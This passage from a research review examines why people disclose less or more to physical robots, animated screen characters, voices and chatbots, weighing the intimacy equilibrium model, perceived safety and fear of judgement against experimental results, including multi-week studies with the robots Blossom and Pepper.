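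The letter f means only that intimacy depends on the items in the brackets. If one of them rises, people compensate by lowering another. The proxemics entry in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the example of strangers in a lift. They have to stand close together, so they turn away from each other and avoid eye contact.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect disclosure. Suppose that the four items add up, and that two people who have just met are comfortable with a total of 10: 3 for eye contact, 2 for proximity, 4 for topic and 1 for smiling. One of them pulls a chair closer, which raises proximity to 4 and the total to 12. The other can get back to 10 by looking away more, which lowers eye contact from 3 to 1, or by changing the subject from a family quarrel to work, which lowers topic from 4 to 2. Only changing the subject reduces disclosure,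 so the model implies that closeness can make people disclose less but doesn't have to.

A robot in the room could have the same effect as the chair. It adds proximity and, if it stares, eye contact. People may then switch to safer topics or just look away.

### Does compensation happen?

Evidence from encounters between people is mixed. Chapman (1975), in *Eye Contact, Physical Proximity, and Laughter*, sat 80 seven-year-olds in pairs, facing each other either 0.8 or 1.7 metres apart, and played a funny story and song through headphones. Under the model, children sitting closer should make less eye contact. When both children could hear the recording, those sitting closer made more, about 147 seconds on average compared with about 100 seconds for those further apart, and also laughed and smiled more. When only one child could hear it, distance made almost no difference to eye contact.

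Chapman concluded that the comfortable level of intimacy can rise while people enjoy something together. He also suggested that closeness can be disarming and help create a confidential atmosphere. If so, a robot's presence might increase disclosure when people like its company. However, the children in his study only listened, so they had no topic of conversation to make more or less personal.

Schneider and Hansvick (1977) also found no compensation in *Gaze and distance as a function of changes in interpersonal gaze*. They had an assistant look at people and then away, or away and then at them. People did not change their distance in response and tended to copy the assistant's gaze instead of countering it.

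Some experiments with machines support the model better. Mutlu describes one in which people in virtual reality walked around a character to read a number on its back. They stayed further from a humanlike character than from an object that did not look human, and women stayed further away when the character made eye contact. Virtual characters can evidently make people want more distance too, at least when people can walk around them.

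*Does a robot's gaze aversion affect human gaze aversion? (2023)* describes an experiment more like the disclosure experiments. Thirty-three men in Stockholm talked to Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask, from 60 to 90 centimetres away. The robot asked six questions, starting with subjects like the weather and becoming more intimate. In one conversation it stared throughout. In another it glanced away for about 0.4 seconds at a time, before its gaze lasted longer than people usually find comfortable. Eye tracking showed that while answering, the men looked away about 92 times on average from the staring robot and 71 times from the one that glanced away (p < .001).

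The men also looked away more as the questions became more intimate, as the model would predict. But the questions came in the same order in every conversation, so tiredness or harder questions could explain the trend. The study measured where the men looked and didn't compare how much they disclosed. It shows that people can compensate for a robot's stare by looking away, which leaves them free to stay on the same topic.

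Powers and colleagues explain that participants' typed answers in the health interview appeared on a display below Pearl's face. Anyone who found Pearl's gaze too intense could easily look at the keys or the text instead. The equilibrium model therefore gives only a weak reason to expect shorter answers to Pearl.

The gaze experiments raise a different problem, because looking away helped only with the screen character. If robots feel closer, the equilibrium model implies that a robot in the room brings people nearer the limit of comfortable intimacy. A robot that looks away should then relieve them more than a character that does the same, and leave them more room for personal topics. NAO's conspicuous head movements and the small samples could explain why this didn't happen.

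A recent experiment may show people compensating through what they disclose. In *From Small Talk to Rapport (2026)*, people worked on a cooperative task with a robot that didn't look human. One version talked a lot about itself, in increasingly personal terms, and the other said less. After adjusting for other differences between participants, the researchers found that people disclosed less to the more forthcoming robot. Reciprocity, the usual pattern between people, would have led them to disclose more.

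According to the equilibrium model, the robot made the conversation too intimate, so people compensated by keeping what they said impersonal. The researchers suggest other reasons. Personal talk may have seemed out of place or insincere coming from such a machine, and the robot's mention of past conversations may have made people worry about privacy.

### Liking a robot and telling it things

*Human-robot proxemics* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) is the experiment that comes closest to linking distance and disclosure. Participants did two tasks with Wakamaru, a humanlike robot. One measured how far away they stayed, and the other measured how much they disclosed. The robot was made likeable for some participants and dislikeable for others, and it either looked at them or looked away.

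People who disliked Wakamaru kept further away when it looked at them, while those who liked it kept about the same distance whether or not it looked at them. Those who disliked it also disclosed less. Mutlu later wrote that the distance results best fitted an "attraction-transformation" model, in which people accept a move towards greater intimacy from someone they like and compensate for one from someone they dislike.

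The disclosure result doesn't in itself show compensation. If staying further away had made up for the robot's gaze, people who disliked the robot could have kept talking about personal things. They may have wanted less intimacy with it from the start, and so both stayed further away and disclosed less. To show compensation in disclosure, the study would have had to find that the robot's gaze changed what people told it, but Mumm and Mutlu's abstract reports only an effect of disliking the robot.

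Their experiment also had no screen character, so it can't show whether robots discourage disclosure more than screens do. It does suggest that disliking a robot makes people tell it less, provided that the researchers compared the two assigned versions rather than sorting people by their own opinions of the robot. If the same were true in the health interview, participants would have told Pearl more than they told the animated face, because they liked Pearl better, but they told Pearl less. Either liking matters less for awkward confessions than it did with Wakamaru, or something else about Pearl discouraged disclosure enough to outweigh it.

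Distance alone is also an unreliable sign of how people feel about a robot. In *How social distance shapes human–robot interaction*, Kim and Mutlu (2014) had people play a card-matching game with a humanlike robot. People enjoyed the game more with the robot close by when it acted as a supervisor, but preferred it further away when it acted as a subordinate. In another experiment, people preferred the robot close when they were competing with it and at a distance when they were cooperating. The experiments had 32 participants each and measured people's experience of the game, not disclosure, but the results suggest that a nearer robot does not always feel more threatening.

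Keeping away from a robot can even be a form of politeness. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space? (2020)*, more agreeable and more conscientious people stood further from a small robot, as did people who found it more humanlike. They may have been giving it the space they would give a person. If so, it would be a mistake to interpret their distance as mistrust.

### Bodily safety and social safety

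"Safe" can refer to two feelings. Bodily safety is the feeling that a machine won't bump into you, trap you or hurt you. Social safety is the feeling that you can say something without facing ridicule, blame or exposure. A person can feel either kind of safety without the other. For example, someone may know that a text chatbot can't injure them but worry that it will keep a copy of the conversation.

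Much of Mutlu's evidence that robots feel less safe concerns physical danger. Tug blocked corridors and bumped into people, and he imagines a hunter-gatherer asking questions about being eaten. The risks of disclosure are mostly social, so it isn't obvious why someone who worries that a robot might roll over their foot would be less willing to admit to hurting a friend.

Bodily unease could still shorten answers, because people who are watching a machine's movements have less attention for typing. But that distraction should also shorten answers to harmless questions, whereas a person worried about social safety would hold back mainly on embarrassing ones.

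No study appears to have tested whether perceived safety links a machine's body to what people disclose to it. Robotics researchers measure perceived safety, often by driving a robot towards or past someone and asking whether the situation felt dangerous. They are studying movement, so they do not usually ask participants for personal information. Powers and colleagues did ask for personal information in their health interview, but their survey had no scale for perceived safety, physical or social.

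A direct test would randomly assign people to a screen character or a robot, ask them about both kinds of safety before the sensitive questions, and then measure disclosure. If the theory is right, people should feel less safe with the robot, and those who feel less safe should disclose less. But anxiety could also explain the second result, because anxious people may both feel unsafe and say little. A more convincing test would change safety directly, for example by putting the robot behind glass, which would remove the bodily danger while leaving the robot's face, voice and presence in the room.

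### The theory against the health interview

The health interview by Powers and colleagues may have come closer to this than its designers intended, because a robot seen over a video link, like one behind glass, cannot bump into anyone. One can also calculate from their measurements how much of each participant's view the machine's face filled. This roughly indicates how close the face looked, since a face of a given size fills more of the view when it is nearer.

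| Listener | Distance from participant | Width of face in participant's view | Could bump into participant | Words about own bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on monitor | 53 cm | About 12° | No | 28.6 |
| Projected agent | 127 cm | About 15° | No | 22.6 |
| Robot over video | 127 cm | About 9° | No | 16.3 |
| Co-located robot | 112 cm | About 10° | Yes | 15.7 |

Distance doesn't explain these word counts. The agent on the monitor was the nearest, at 53 centimetres, and people wrote the most to it. The other three listeners were between 112 and 127 centimetres away, but people wrote about six or seven more words to the projected agent than to the robots. Apparent closeness doesn't explain the counts either, since both agents' faces filled more of the view than either robot's.

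Concern for bodily safety doesn't explain the results well either. Only the co-located robot could have touched anyone, so if that worried people, they should have written more to the robot on video, but they wrote almost the same amount to both. For half of the people in each robot group, the robot was also supposed to drive up to the participant at the start. If a machine that moves under its own power makes people wary, those participants should have said less. Powers and colleagues found that the approach had no systematic effect on the conversation, but the robot failed to approach in some sessions, which weakens the comparison.

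The robot on video is a particular problem for Mutlu's version of the theory. Drawing on a survey by Li, he writes that a robot seen through video affects people more like a virtual character than like a robot in the room. People should then have told it about as much as they told the animated face. In a 1976 experiment, *Distance, Gaze and the Intimacy Equilibrium Model* found that people on a video link did not feel as remote from each other as expected, but that the possible ill effects of too much intimacy were less noticeable. If video reduces the pressure of being together, it should also have made Pearl easier to confide in.

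The results are some evidence against the theory, but too few people took part to rule it out. The published test implies a spread of roughly 20 words between people in the same group. If the missing data were distributed evenly across the groups, the true difference between the two robots could be up to about ten words in either direction. The theory's prediction that the robot on video would do about as well as the projected agent is also within the margin of error.

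The trust ratings don't fit the theory either. Participants told the most to the agent on the monitor, which they trusted least, and the least to the co-located robot, which they trusted most. These results don't support Mutlu's suggestion that people may withhold information from a robot because they don't yet trust it.

When Mutlu describes earlier research, he groups voice assistants with animated characters as virtual agents. If the theory covers voice assistants, people in the Glasgow experiments by Laban and colleagues should have said more to the loudspeaker than to NAO, but they said about the same amount to both. However, Mutlu's detailed argument is about characters on screens, and a loudspeaker has no stage or story and sits in the user's own room. The Glasgow result is therefore more a reason to limit the theory to visible characters than to reject it.

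### Fixed distance, fiction and time

A defender of the theory could reply that people respond to whether a machine can come closer, not to how close it already is. People sit half a metre from a computer every day without feeling crowded, because the computer stays where it is. This would explain why the nearest listener did so well. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* offers some support. It found indications that people in a confined area preferred to walk closer to a robot than they let it come to them, so they may mind a short distance less when they have chosen it.

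Fixed distance does not explain the result for the robot on video, which was also confined to a screen. A defender of the theory could explain it by believability instead. Pearl was a real machine, even on video, while the animated face was fictional. On this view, people hold back from things they take to be real, and it doesn't matter much whether those things are in the room.

This revised theory fits the pattern of averages better than the original, but it requires abandoning Mutlu's view that a robot on video works like a virtual character, and it leaves almost nothing for bodily danger to explain. It is also hard to distinguish from the possibility that people treated the animated face as a kind of form to fill in.

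An experiment could test the revised theory by showing everyone the same animated face, asking them the same questions, and telling half of them that the face was a live image of a real robot in the next room. If people hold back because a robot is real, those who believed they were seeing one should disclose less. Size, movement and speech would be the same for both groups, so they could not explain the result.

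Mutlu thinks that meeting a virtual character in virtual or augmented reality is much like meeting a robot, which suggests that people should be more guarded with it than with one on a flat screen. But several people interviewed for *If I Can See You (2026)* thought that a visible, human-sized body would lead people to share more with an AI companion. Their predictions are weak evidence of how people would behave, and the interviews were about close relationships with AI. As with Wakamaru, people may welcome closeness from something they like and avoid it from a stranger.

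Another defense of the theory is that the health interview was short, and people may need longer to work out what a robot is and whether it is harmless. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot (2021)* cites earlier research in which the distance people found comfortable shrank within the first one or two sessions. People also seem to tell robots more as they get to know them. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an earlier experiment in which disclosure to a social robot rose over ten conversations in five weeks.

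Those ten conversations took place online, so the robot posed no physical danger for people to get used to. The experiment also had no screen character for comparison. If disclosure to a screen character rises just as fast, the difference between the two stays the same, and the increase is not evidence of a fear specific to robots. The theory would be supported if people at first disclosed much more to the character than to the robot, and this difference shrank over several weeks as they learned that the robot was safe.

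Familiarity may also change how social a robot seems, not just how frightening it is. Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues (2013), in *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction*, had people repeatedly pass a mobile robot in a hallway. How the robot used the space affected its perceived social presence, but its gaze had no significant effect. Over repeated encounters, people also saw the robot more as a social being and attributed more emotion to it. If such a robot later asked personal questions, people might be less afraid of its movements but more concerned about what it thought of them. Fiore and colleagues also cite a five-week study in which social presence fell as children played games with a robot cat, so whether familiarity raises or lowers social presence may depend on what the robot can do.

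A defender of the theory could still answer the trust ratings by pointing out that people can think a machine is honest and competent and still not want to look bad in front of it. Many people trust their doctor but understate how much they drink. Participants may have rated Pearl highly because they took it seriously, and been more careful about what they admitted for the same reason. Their discomfort would then come from the thought of being judged, which a face or a watching eye on a screen might also cause.

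## Experiments on faces, anonymity and fear of judgement

People may hold back from a robot, as they do from a human interviewer, because it feels as if someone is judging them. Powers and colleagues used this explanation, called evaluation apprehension, to account for the short answers people typed to Pearl. On this view, a robot is one of many things that can feel like an audience, and its body matters only if it strengthens that feeling.

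According to Mutlu's safety theory, people's caution depends on whether they meet a screen character or a robot. If fear of judgement is the real cause, caution should depend on who seems to be listening. People should become more guarded with the same on-screen character once they learn that a person is watching through it. They should also tell more to a voice without a face than to an animated character, although neither can touch them. Both effects should be largest for embarrassing questions and for people who worry a lot about what others think.

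### One character, two stories about who controls it

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, distinguish the "mere presence" of another person from the "mere belief" that someone is judging one's answers at that moment. They illustrate the difference with a survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question face to face, but the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. People respond more honestly this way than when they answer aloud, even though the interviewer is present and someone will eventually read the answer.

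To test only the effect of believing that a person or a computer was in control, the researchers recruited 239 adults through the classifieds site Craigslist to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. The interviewer began with easy questions, such as where participants were from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with what they were most proud of. The experimenter told some participants that the interviewer ran on artificial intelligence, and told others that a colleague in another room controlled it like a puppet and would see and hear them. The experimenter told both groups that they would remain anonymous. In both groups, a hidden operator chose the interviewer's responses in some sessions and software chose them in the rest.

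People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, scoring 16.5 against 18.6 (p = .03). They also scored lower on a scale of impression management, or trying to look good, at 56.3 against 59.8 (p = .05). Whether an operator was really there made no difference to either score. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 of a standard deviation, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

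The analysis included only 154 people. Most of the other 85 had given the wrong answer when asked who controlled the character. Excluding them makes sense in a study of belief, but it partly undoes the random assignment, because people who doubt an experimenter's story may also differ in how much they fear judgement. Both scores also come from questionnaires that people filled in after the interview, and neither measures how much they disclosed during it.

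A journal article by the same team, apparently about the same experiment, includes measures closer to behaviour. According to its abstract, quoted by Hatmaker in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, people who believed they were talking to a computer also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

The character's face, size and distance were the same in both groups, so the safety theory in its original form can't explain the difference. The theory could be defended by adding that a character controlled by a person no longer feels fictional, but this is very close to saying that people fear being judged, because they would be reacting to the person and not to the machine's body.

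Other experiments that changed people's beliefs in this way had different results. *Talking surveys* summarises an experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues in which people shared more with a character that behaved more realistically, whether they took it for a human or a program. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot called Sam, and found it more comforting, when the researchers introduced it as a human.

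Most participants in that experiment suspected Sam was a chatbot too. Gratch and colleagues excluded people who did not accept the story they were told, so the two experiments may have studied opposite kinds of participant. Someone who doesn't believe a person is there has no added reason to fear judgement, and a human introduction may make the chat feel friendlier. Being told that a stranger is watching you on a screen is also much less inviting than being introduced to Sam.

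### A voice with no face

Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, tested whether a face alone makes people hold back. They randomly assigned 158 students to answer sensitive, open-ended questions from a computer voice with no face, an animated humanlike interviewer or a human interviewer. Trained judges scored the answers using a scheme that *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* reproduces. It has twelve items rated from 1 to 5, including shame, embarrassing information and admissions of guilt or failure, so it comes much closer than a word count to measuring what people fear being judged for.

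Students disclosed significantly more to the voice alone than to the two interviewers with faces taken together. Disclosure did not differ significantly between the animated interviewer and the human. With roughly 50 students in each group, a moderate difference between those two could have gone undetected, so the result doesn't show that an animated face inhibits people as much as a real one.

Fear of judgement, unlike the safety theory, would explain why a screen character might do worse than a voice, but only if people respond to a face as an audience even when they know that nobody is behind it. Gratch and colleagues note that people sometimes treat computers as if they were human, and may therefore try to impress a virtual interviewer. They cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients gave a virtual human more socially desirable answers over time, while patients using a text system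 gave fewer.

In an earlier experiment, *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, Lind, Schober and colleagues put survey questions to 235 people. Some heard only a recording of an interviewer's voice, some met the interviewer in person, and others saw one of two animated faces that used her voice and copied her facial movements, one in more detail than the other. According to *Talking surveys*, people disclosed less to an animated face than to the voice alone on questions where an honest answer might make them look bad.

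The researchers made this comparison on the ten questions where answers to the voice and to the human interviewer had differed, generally with more disclosure to the voice. This focuses the test on questions where the interviewer matters, but it also exaggerates the voice's advantage. Some of those questions will have qualified because people in the voice group happened to give unusually frank answers, whereas answers to the animated faces played no part in the selection.

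Evidence from other surveys is mixed. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a humanlike interface than to a text-based one, but notes that other researchers have found little support for this effect in social surveys.

### When the listener is known to be human

In *The Effect of Behavioral Realism and Form Realism of Real-Time Avatar Faces*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2006) studied pairs of people who talked through computers. Some pairs used a video link, some used only their voices, and the rest saw an "emotibox", a block whose colour, shape and angle changed with the other person's facial expressions. Everyone knew their partner was human, so the experiment varied how much of that partner they could see.

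People disclosed least over video, both in what they said and in what their faces showed. They disclosed more through the emotibox, which conveyed a partner's reactions without showing the face. This suggests that seeing a face inhibits disclosure more than knowing that someone is reacting. But video also shows people's own faces to their partners, so the experiment can't separate the discomfort of seeing a partner from the discomfort of being seen.

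People felt the least sense of being together with the emotibox, but they did not disclose the least to it. In the health interview, too, how much people disclosed did not match how strongly they felt they were with someone, so this feeling appears to be a poor guide to disclosure.

### Faces that made people say more

*Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* took its open questions and scoring scheme from Pickard and Roster, but did not find that a face inhibits people. In the study, 178 people, mostly aged 18 to 35, typed answers to a text chatbot that showed a slightly stylised photograph of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. When the chatbot asked about their greatest fear, people who saw the woman gave deeper answers than those who saw the robot (p = .002) or no picture (p = .035), and wrote more.

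The other three open questions, including one about what people disliked most about their own looks, showed no such difference. If a face makes people afraid of being judged, the question about looks should have been among the most affected. The positive result is also uncertain. Comparing three chatbots in pairs on four questions, by both depth and word count, gives 24 tests, so about one would probably be significant by chance. The four significant results all concern the same question, and people who write more usually reveal more, so together they are much weaker evidence than four separate findings.

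One result in the study does resemble impression management. People who saw the woman's picture claimed to have offered a stranger their seat more often than people who saw no picture (p = .006). The groups were assigned at random, so those who saw her were probably not that much more courteous in daily life. They may have wanted to look good to her, even while telling her more about their fears.

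A still photograph also imitates a person much less closely than the animated interviewer that Pickard and Roster used. *Talking surveys*, which Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric published in June 2026, tested something closer to a real interviewer. Half of its 80 UK participants talked aloud to a photorealistic video character, and the other half used a chatbot. Both systems ran on a language model and asked follow-up questions about people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. Across 2,265 responses, people gave the character more detailed and informative answers. They were no more satisfied with it, and some complained about delays or found it uncanny.

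Unlike the chatbot, the character had a voice as well as a face, and the researchers cite evidence that spoken answers to open questions cover more topics than written ones. People may therefore have said more because talking is easier than typing. The researchers examined the quality of survey answers in general and did not focus on embarrassing subjects. Their results show that a very realistic face need not make people terse, but not whether people would admit to something shameful in front of it.

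### A robot that talked about other people

In the experiments above, the possible judge was the interviewer or someone watching through it. *From Small Talk to Rapport*, published in August 2026, suggests that people may also worry about who will hear their words later. The robot, an industrial arm with no face, sorted plastic pipes by colour while a participant sorted fittings by shape. A language model supplied its small talk. The robot said little about itself to 25 participants, while to another 25 it kept mentioning things from earlier conversations, all of them invented.

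The researchers classed each remark by a participant as showing no, low or high disclosure. Participants said about as many words to both versions, but their remarks to the one that talked about earlier conversations were less personal (p = .042). The estimated odds of a remark falling into a more personal category were about 37% lower with that version.

That reduction may apply mainly to things people volunteered. A direct question from the robot increased disclosure more in the group that heard about earlier conversations. If the researchers coded their variables in the usual way, the two estimates almost cancel out when the robot asked a question (−0.46 + 0.45). Both groups would then have answered its questions about as openly, but the group that heard about earlier conversations would have volunteered less.

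One participant expected the robot to tell another worker what people said, and added, "So I didn't say anything afterwards." Another, who had met the quieter version, imagined complaining about a boss and the boss getting access to the recording. Both were thinking of human listeners. A robot arm can pass on what people say even if it can't form an opinion of them. The robot's physical form and movements were the same in both groups, so bodily safety can't explain the difference between them.

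But these are comments from two people, and the participant who stopped talking also felt that the robot was trying to trick people into sharing. Others found its small talk insincere. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, October 2026) suggests that a machine can put people off by talking about itself, even if it repeats nobody's secrets. In the experiment, 193 students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a human. Depending on the session, the counsellor said nothing about its own experiences, mentioned them lightly or described deep emotions.

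Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little about itself, and less close when it described deep emotions. With the human-looking counsellor, ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. Jang and colleagues measured what students thought of the counsellor, not what they told it, so the experiment doesn't show that a mismatch between looks and talk reduces disclosure. But it makes the mismatch a reasonable alternative explanation to people's fear that the robot will repeat what they say. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the industrial arm talk equally often about either its own invented tastes or what other workers had told it. If people fear having their words repeated, only the second version should make them disclose less.

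### Who holds back, and about what

Fear of judgement should affect disclosure most in people who feel it strongly. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang and Gratch, 2010), 108 people answered ten questions from a stranger, including what they felt most guilty about and their most common sexual fantasy. A third saw the interviewer on ordinary video, a third on video filtered to show only outlines, and a third saw an animated character that nodded and shifted posture in response to them. Shyer people disclosed more intimate things than less shy people when they saw the character (standardized coefficient .48, p < .01), but shyness made no significant difference with either kind of video.

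The participants who saw the character believed that another person controlled it. They had also been told that the interviewer would see them in the same form as they saw the interviewer, so they thought an animated face hid their own. This anonymity may have encouraged the shy participants more than anything about the character did. That would fit fear of judgement well, but it would not support the idea that people open up because they think no human is there.

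Kang and Gratch conclude that shy people disclosed more to the character than to people on video. Their analysis shows only that shyness predicted disclosure in one group and not in the other two, the same weakness as in the comparison of the two gaze experiments. They don't report testing whether the effect of shyness differed between the three groups, and each group had only 36 people.

Differences between men and women are less consistent. In *Robot Social Presence and Gender*, Schermerhorn, Scheutz and Crowell (2008) found that men tended to see a robot as more humanlike and women as more machine-like, and that men gave more socially desirable answers to its survey. Women also confessed more than men in the health interview. Together these results suggest that men feel more judged by a robot than women do. But in the experiment with the industrial arm, men reported telling the robot more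 than women did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. This was their own impression of how much they had disclosed, and the topics were hardly embarrassing, so it may not contradict the other results, but it makes a general rule about gender hard to defend.

Whether people prefer a machine could depend on the topic. Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*, asked American undergraduates to imagine visiting a new doctor. In one survey, 77 students said whether they would rather give their health history to the doctor or to a virtual assistant. Most had a strong preference one way or the other. On average they preferred the doctor, except for a category that covered sexual behaviour and drug use, where neither was significantly preferred.

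In a later survey, 144 students rated how truthful they would be with a doctor and with a virtual assistant. They generally expected to be more truthful with the doctor. Sexual history was the exception, but the difference in favour of the assistant was slight and not statistically significant (p = .12). Jorgenson and colleagues conclude that virtual assistants are unlikely to solve the problem of patients hiding things from doctors. Their evidence is what students expect to do, though, and people may be bad at predicting how they'll feel when a real doctor asks about their sex life. The surveys do give a reason to confide in someone who can judge you, because that person can also help, for example by treating an infection.

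### Judgement and safety compared

| Result | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| People wrote less to a robot than to an animated face, even when the robot was only on video | Judgement, if a real robot feels more like an audience; the safety theory predicts more disclosure over video |
| Well-timed glances away increased disclosure to a screen character but not to a robot | Safety, though Mutlu devised the theory to explain this result |
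| People told a human more than a robot or a loudspeaker about mild topics | Neither |
| Gratch and colleagues: less fear when people believed a computer was in control | Judgement |
| PsyPost: more disclosure to a chatbot introduced as human | Neither; warmth may explain it |
| Pickard and Roster: more disclosure to a voice than to faces | Judgement, if a face is enough to create an audience |
| Bailenson and colleagues: least disclosure over video | Judgement |
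| *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*: deeper answers about fears to a chatbot with a woman's photograph | Neither |
| *Talking surveys*: more detailed answers to a photorealistic face | Neither; speaking instead of typing may explain it |
| *From Small Talk to Rapport*: less disclosure to a robot that mentioned earlier conversations | Judgement, or a mismatch between the robot's looks and its talk |
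| Kang and Gratch: shy people disclosed more than others to an animated character | Judgement, probably through anonymity |

Fear of judgement explains more of these results than the safety theory does, partly because it is more flexible. Almost anything can count as an audience, including a person in another room, a face that no person controls, or a colleague who might hear about the conversation later. If researchers decide what counted as an audience only after seeing who held back, no result can contradict the explanation. The experiment by Gratch and colleagues is more convincing in this respect because they specified the audience in advance and measured the fear itself.

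The results that neither theory explains mostly involve mild questions, or listeners that seemed warm or lively. A face may make people both afraid of being judged and eager to talk. When there is little to be ashamed of, the wish to talk could easily outweigh the fear. That would explain why people in the Glasgow experiments said most to the experimenter, and why people in Pickard and Roster's experiment told most to a voice without a face.

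None of these experiments tested whether fear of judgement explains the difference between virtual agents and physical robots, the comparison that started the debate. Researchers could test this by interviewing people with either an animated face or a robot in the room, telling half of each group that an operator was listening and the other half that nobody would hear their answers, and asking everyone how afraid they were of being judged. If people hold back from the robot because it feels like an audience, they should report more fear of judgement with the robot than with the face, and the difference in how much they disclose should shrink once the analysis accounts for that fear. If they hold back just as much from a robot that they don't feel judged by, something else about sharing a room with it must be responsible.

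## Studies over weeks, and interviews about close relationships with AI

In the comparisons of robots with screen characters and loudspeakers described so far, each person met a machine only once. People may be guarded with an unfamiliar robot and relax once they have told it something and nothing bad has happened. They may also find it fascinating at first and lose interest within a week. So what they tell a machine in the first 15 minutes may differ from what they tell it after two weeks.

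### Two weeks with a robot or a chatbot

In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) studied 26 students who spent two weeks doing exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Fourteen students did the exercises with Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover that stood on the desk in their room. The other twelve used a text chatbot. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 wrote the messages for both groups, and everyone typed their answers into the same web page. Blossom also read each message aloud, moving its head as it spoke. While it waited, it raised and lowered its head as if breathing.

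In one exercise, students looked for evidence against a distorted thought, and in the other they worked out what had triggered a problem and how to cope with it. Four trained undergraduates coded every reply as high or low in evaluative intimacy (feelings, opinions and judgements) and in descriptive intimacy (personal facts), and noted whether the student was taking part actively or passively. The coders agreed on about 79% of the intimacy ratings. The researchers analysed only each student's first and last day.

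| Average share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High evaluative intimacy | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Active engagement | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The two groups changed in opposite directions on both measures, and the changes differed significantly in evaluative intimacy (p = .01) and engagement (p = .03). Based on the published test, the true difference in evaluative intimacy could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Conversations averaged 11 or 12 turns, so the robot group's increase amounts to roughly two more emotional or opinionated replies per conversation, and the chatbot group's decrease to about one fewer.

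Kian and colleagues write that evaluative intimacy increased significantly with the robot, but their test shows only that the two groups changed differently. The difference could come from robot users opening up, chatbot users becoming more reserved, or both.

The robot group's average for descriptive intimacy was also higher (0.29 against 0.21), but the difference was not significant. A larger study might find an effect there too. The researchers conclude that the exercises affected evaluative intimacy more than descriptive intimacy, but they didn't directly compare the two effects.

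This trial does not show a robot overcoming an early disadvantage like the one in the health interview, where people wrote more to an animated face than to a robot. The chatbot had no clear lead on the first day. The robot group's average was slightly higher from the start, while its median, the score of the middle student, was slightly lower (0.22 against 0.26). The chatbot also had no face or voice, so the trial provides little evidence about how a virtual agent would have done.

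### Voice, anxiety and the choice of day

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) describe what is evidently the same trial more fully in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, and include a third group of twelve students who filled in ordinary worksheets. They point out that Blossom, unlike the chatbot, had both a body and a voice, and that their design cannot separate the effects of the two. Hearing a sympathetic sentence may draw out more feeling than reading it, whether it comes from a robot or a loudspeaker. They suggest adding a comparison with a chatbot that speaks or a character on a screen.

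The students who got the robot were also more anxious. Before their first session they averaged 66 on an anxiety scale, compared with 47 for the chatbot users (p = .025). The researchers think the robot made them nervous, and in interviews afterwards robot users described first-day nerves. But the gap was similar on the seventh day, when robot users averaged 56 before the session and chatbot users 39. The robot users had also started with somewhat higher scores on a questionnaire about general distress, though that difference was not significant.

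The results may reflect differences between the students in the two groups, since neither paper describes the assignment as random. Anxious students have more worries to express in an exercise about worries, so the robot group's higher anxiety at the start could explain why its replies were more emotional overall. It explains the change over time less well, because most of the gap in disclosure appeared later.

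Using the last day in the comparison causes another problem, because many students chose when their last session would be. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the next seven. On average, robot users came back on 2.1 of the optional days and chatbot users on 3.7, a difference that was not significant. One student said they went to Blossom when they felt "crappy that day". A last session on a bad day will contain more feeling, regardless of how the student's attitude to the robot has developed. With about ten sessions from each student, the researchers could have looked for a steady trend instead of comparing two days.

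Coding the replies for intimacy showed a difference between the groups that word counts would have missed. The averages were 225 words with the robot and 169 with the chatbot, but the counts varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = .31).

More emotional replies did not clearly bring more relief. Over the two weeks, general distress fell by 1.2 standard deviations among the students with worksheets, who had no listener, and by 0.6 among those with the robot. It did not change significantly among those with the chatbot. Each group had only about a dozen students, so a larger trial could easily rank them differently.

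### Five weeks of video calls with Pepper

Two longer studies followed people who talked to the humanoid robot Pepper. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), 39 adults in Britain talked to it ten times over five weeks. Pepper asked three questions per session about subjects such as work, money, friendships and health. An experimenter secretly chose its replies from a prepared list that included "I understand" and "I am sorry to hear that". The questions referred to the Covid-19 pandemic for only one of the two groups.

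In 2025, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* repeated the version without the pandemic. The 34 participants cared for a relative or friend who was ill, disabled or elderly, and most had done so for at least three years. Caregivers often hide their worries to protect the person they care for, so the researchers hoped a robot would give them a chance to talk about themselves.

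In both studies, people said more over the weeks. In the statistical model for the caregivers, the average answer grew from about 52 words in the first session to 111 in the tenth. Topics came in random order, so the increase was not due to more personal questions coming later. The caregivers' own ratings of how much they had disclosed rose far less, from about 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. They may have learned to give fuller answers without feeling they were revealing much more.

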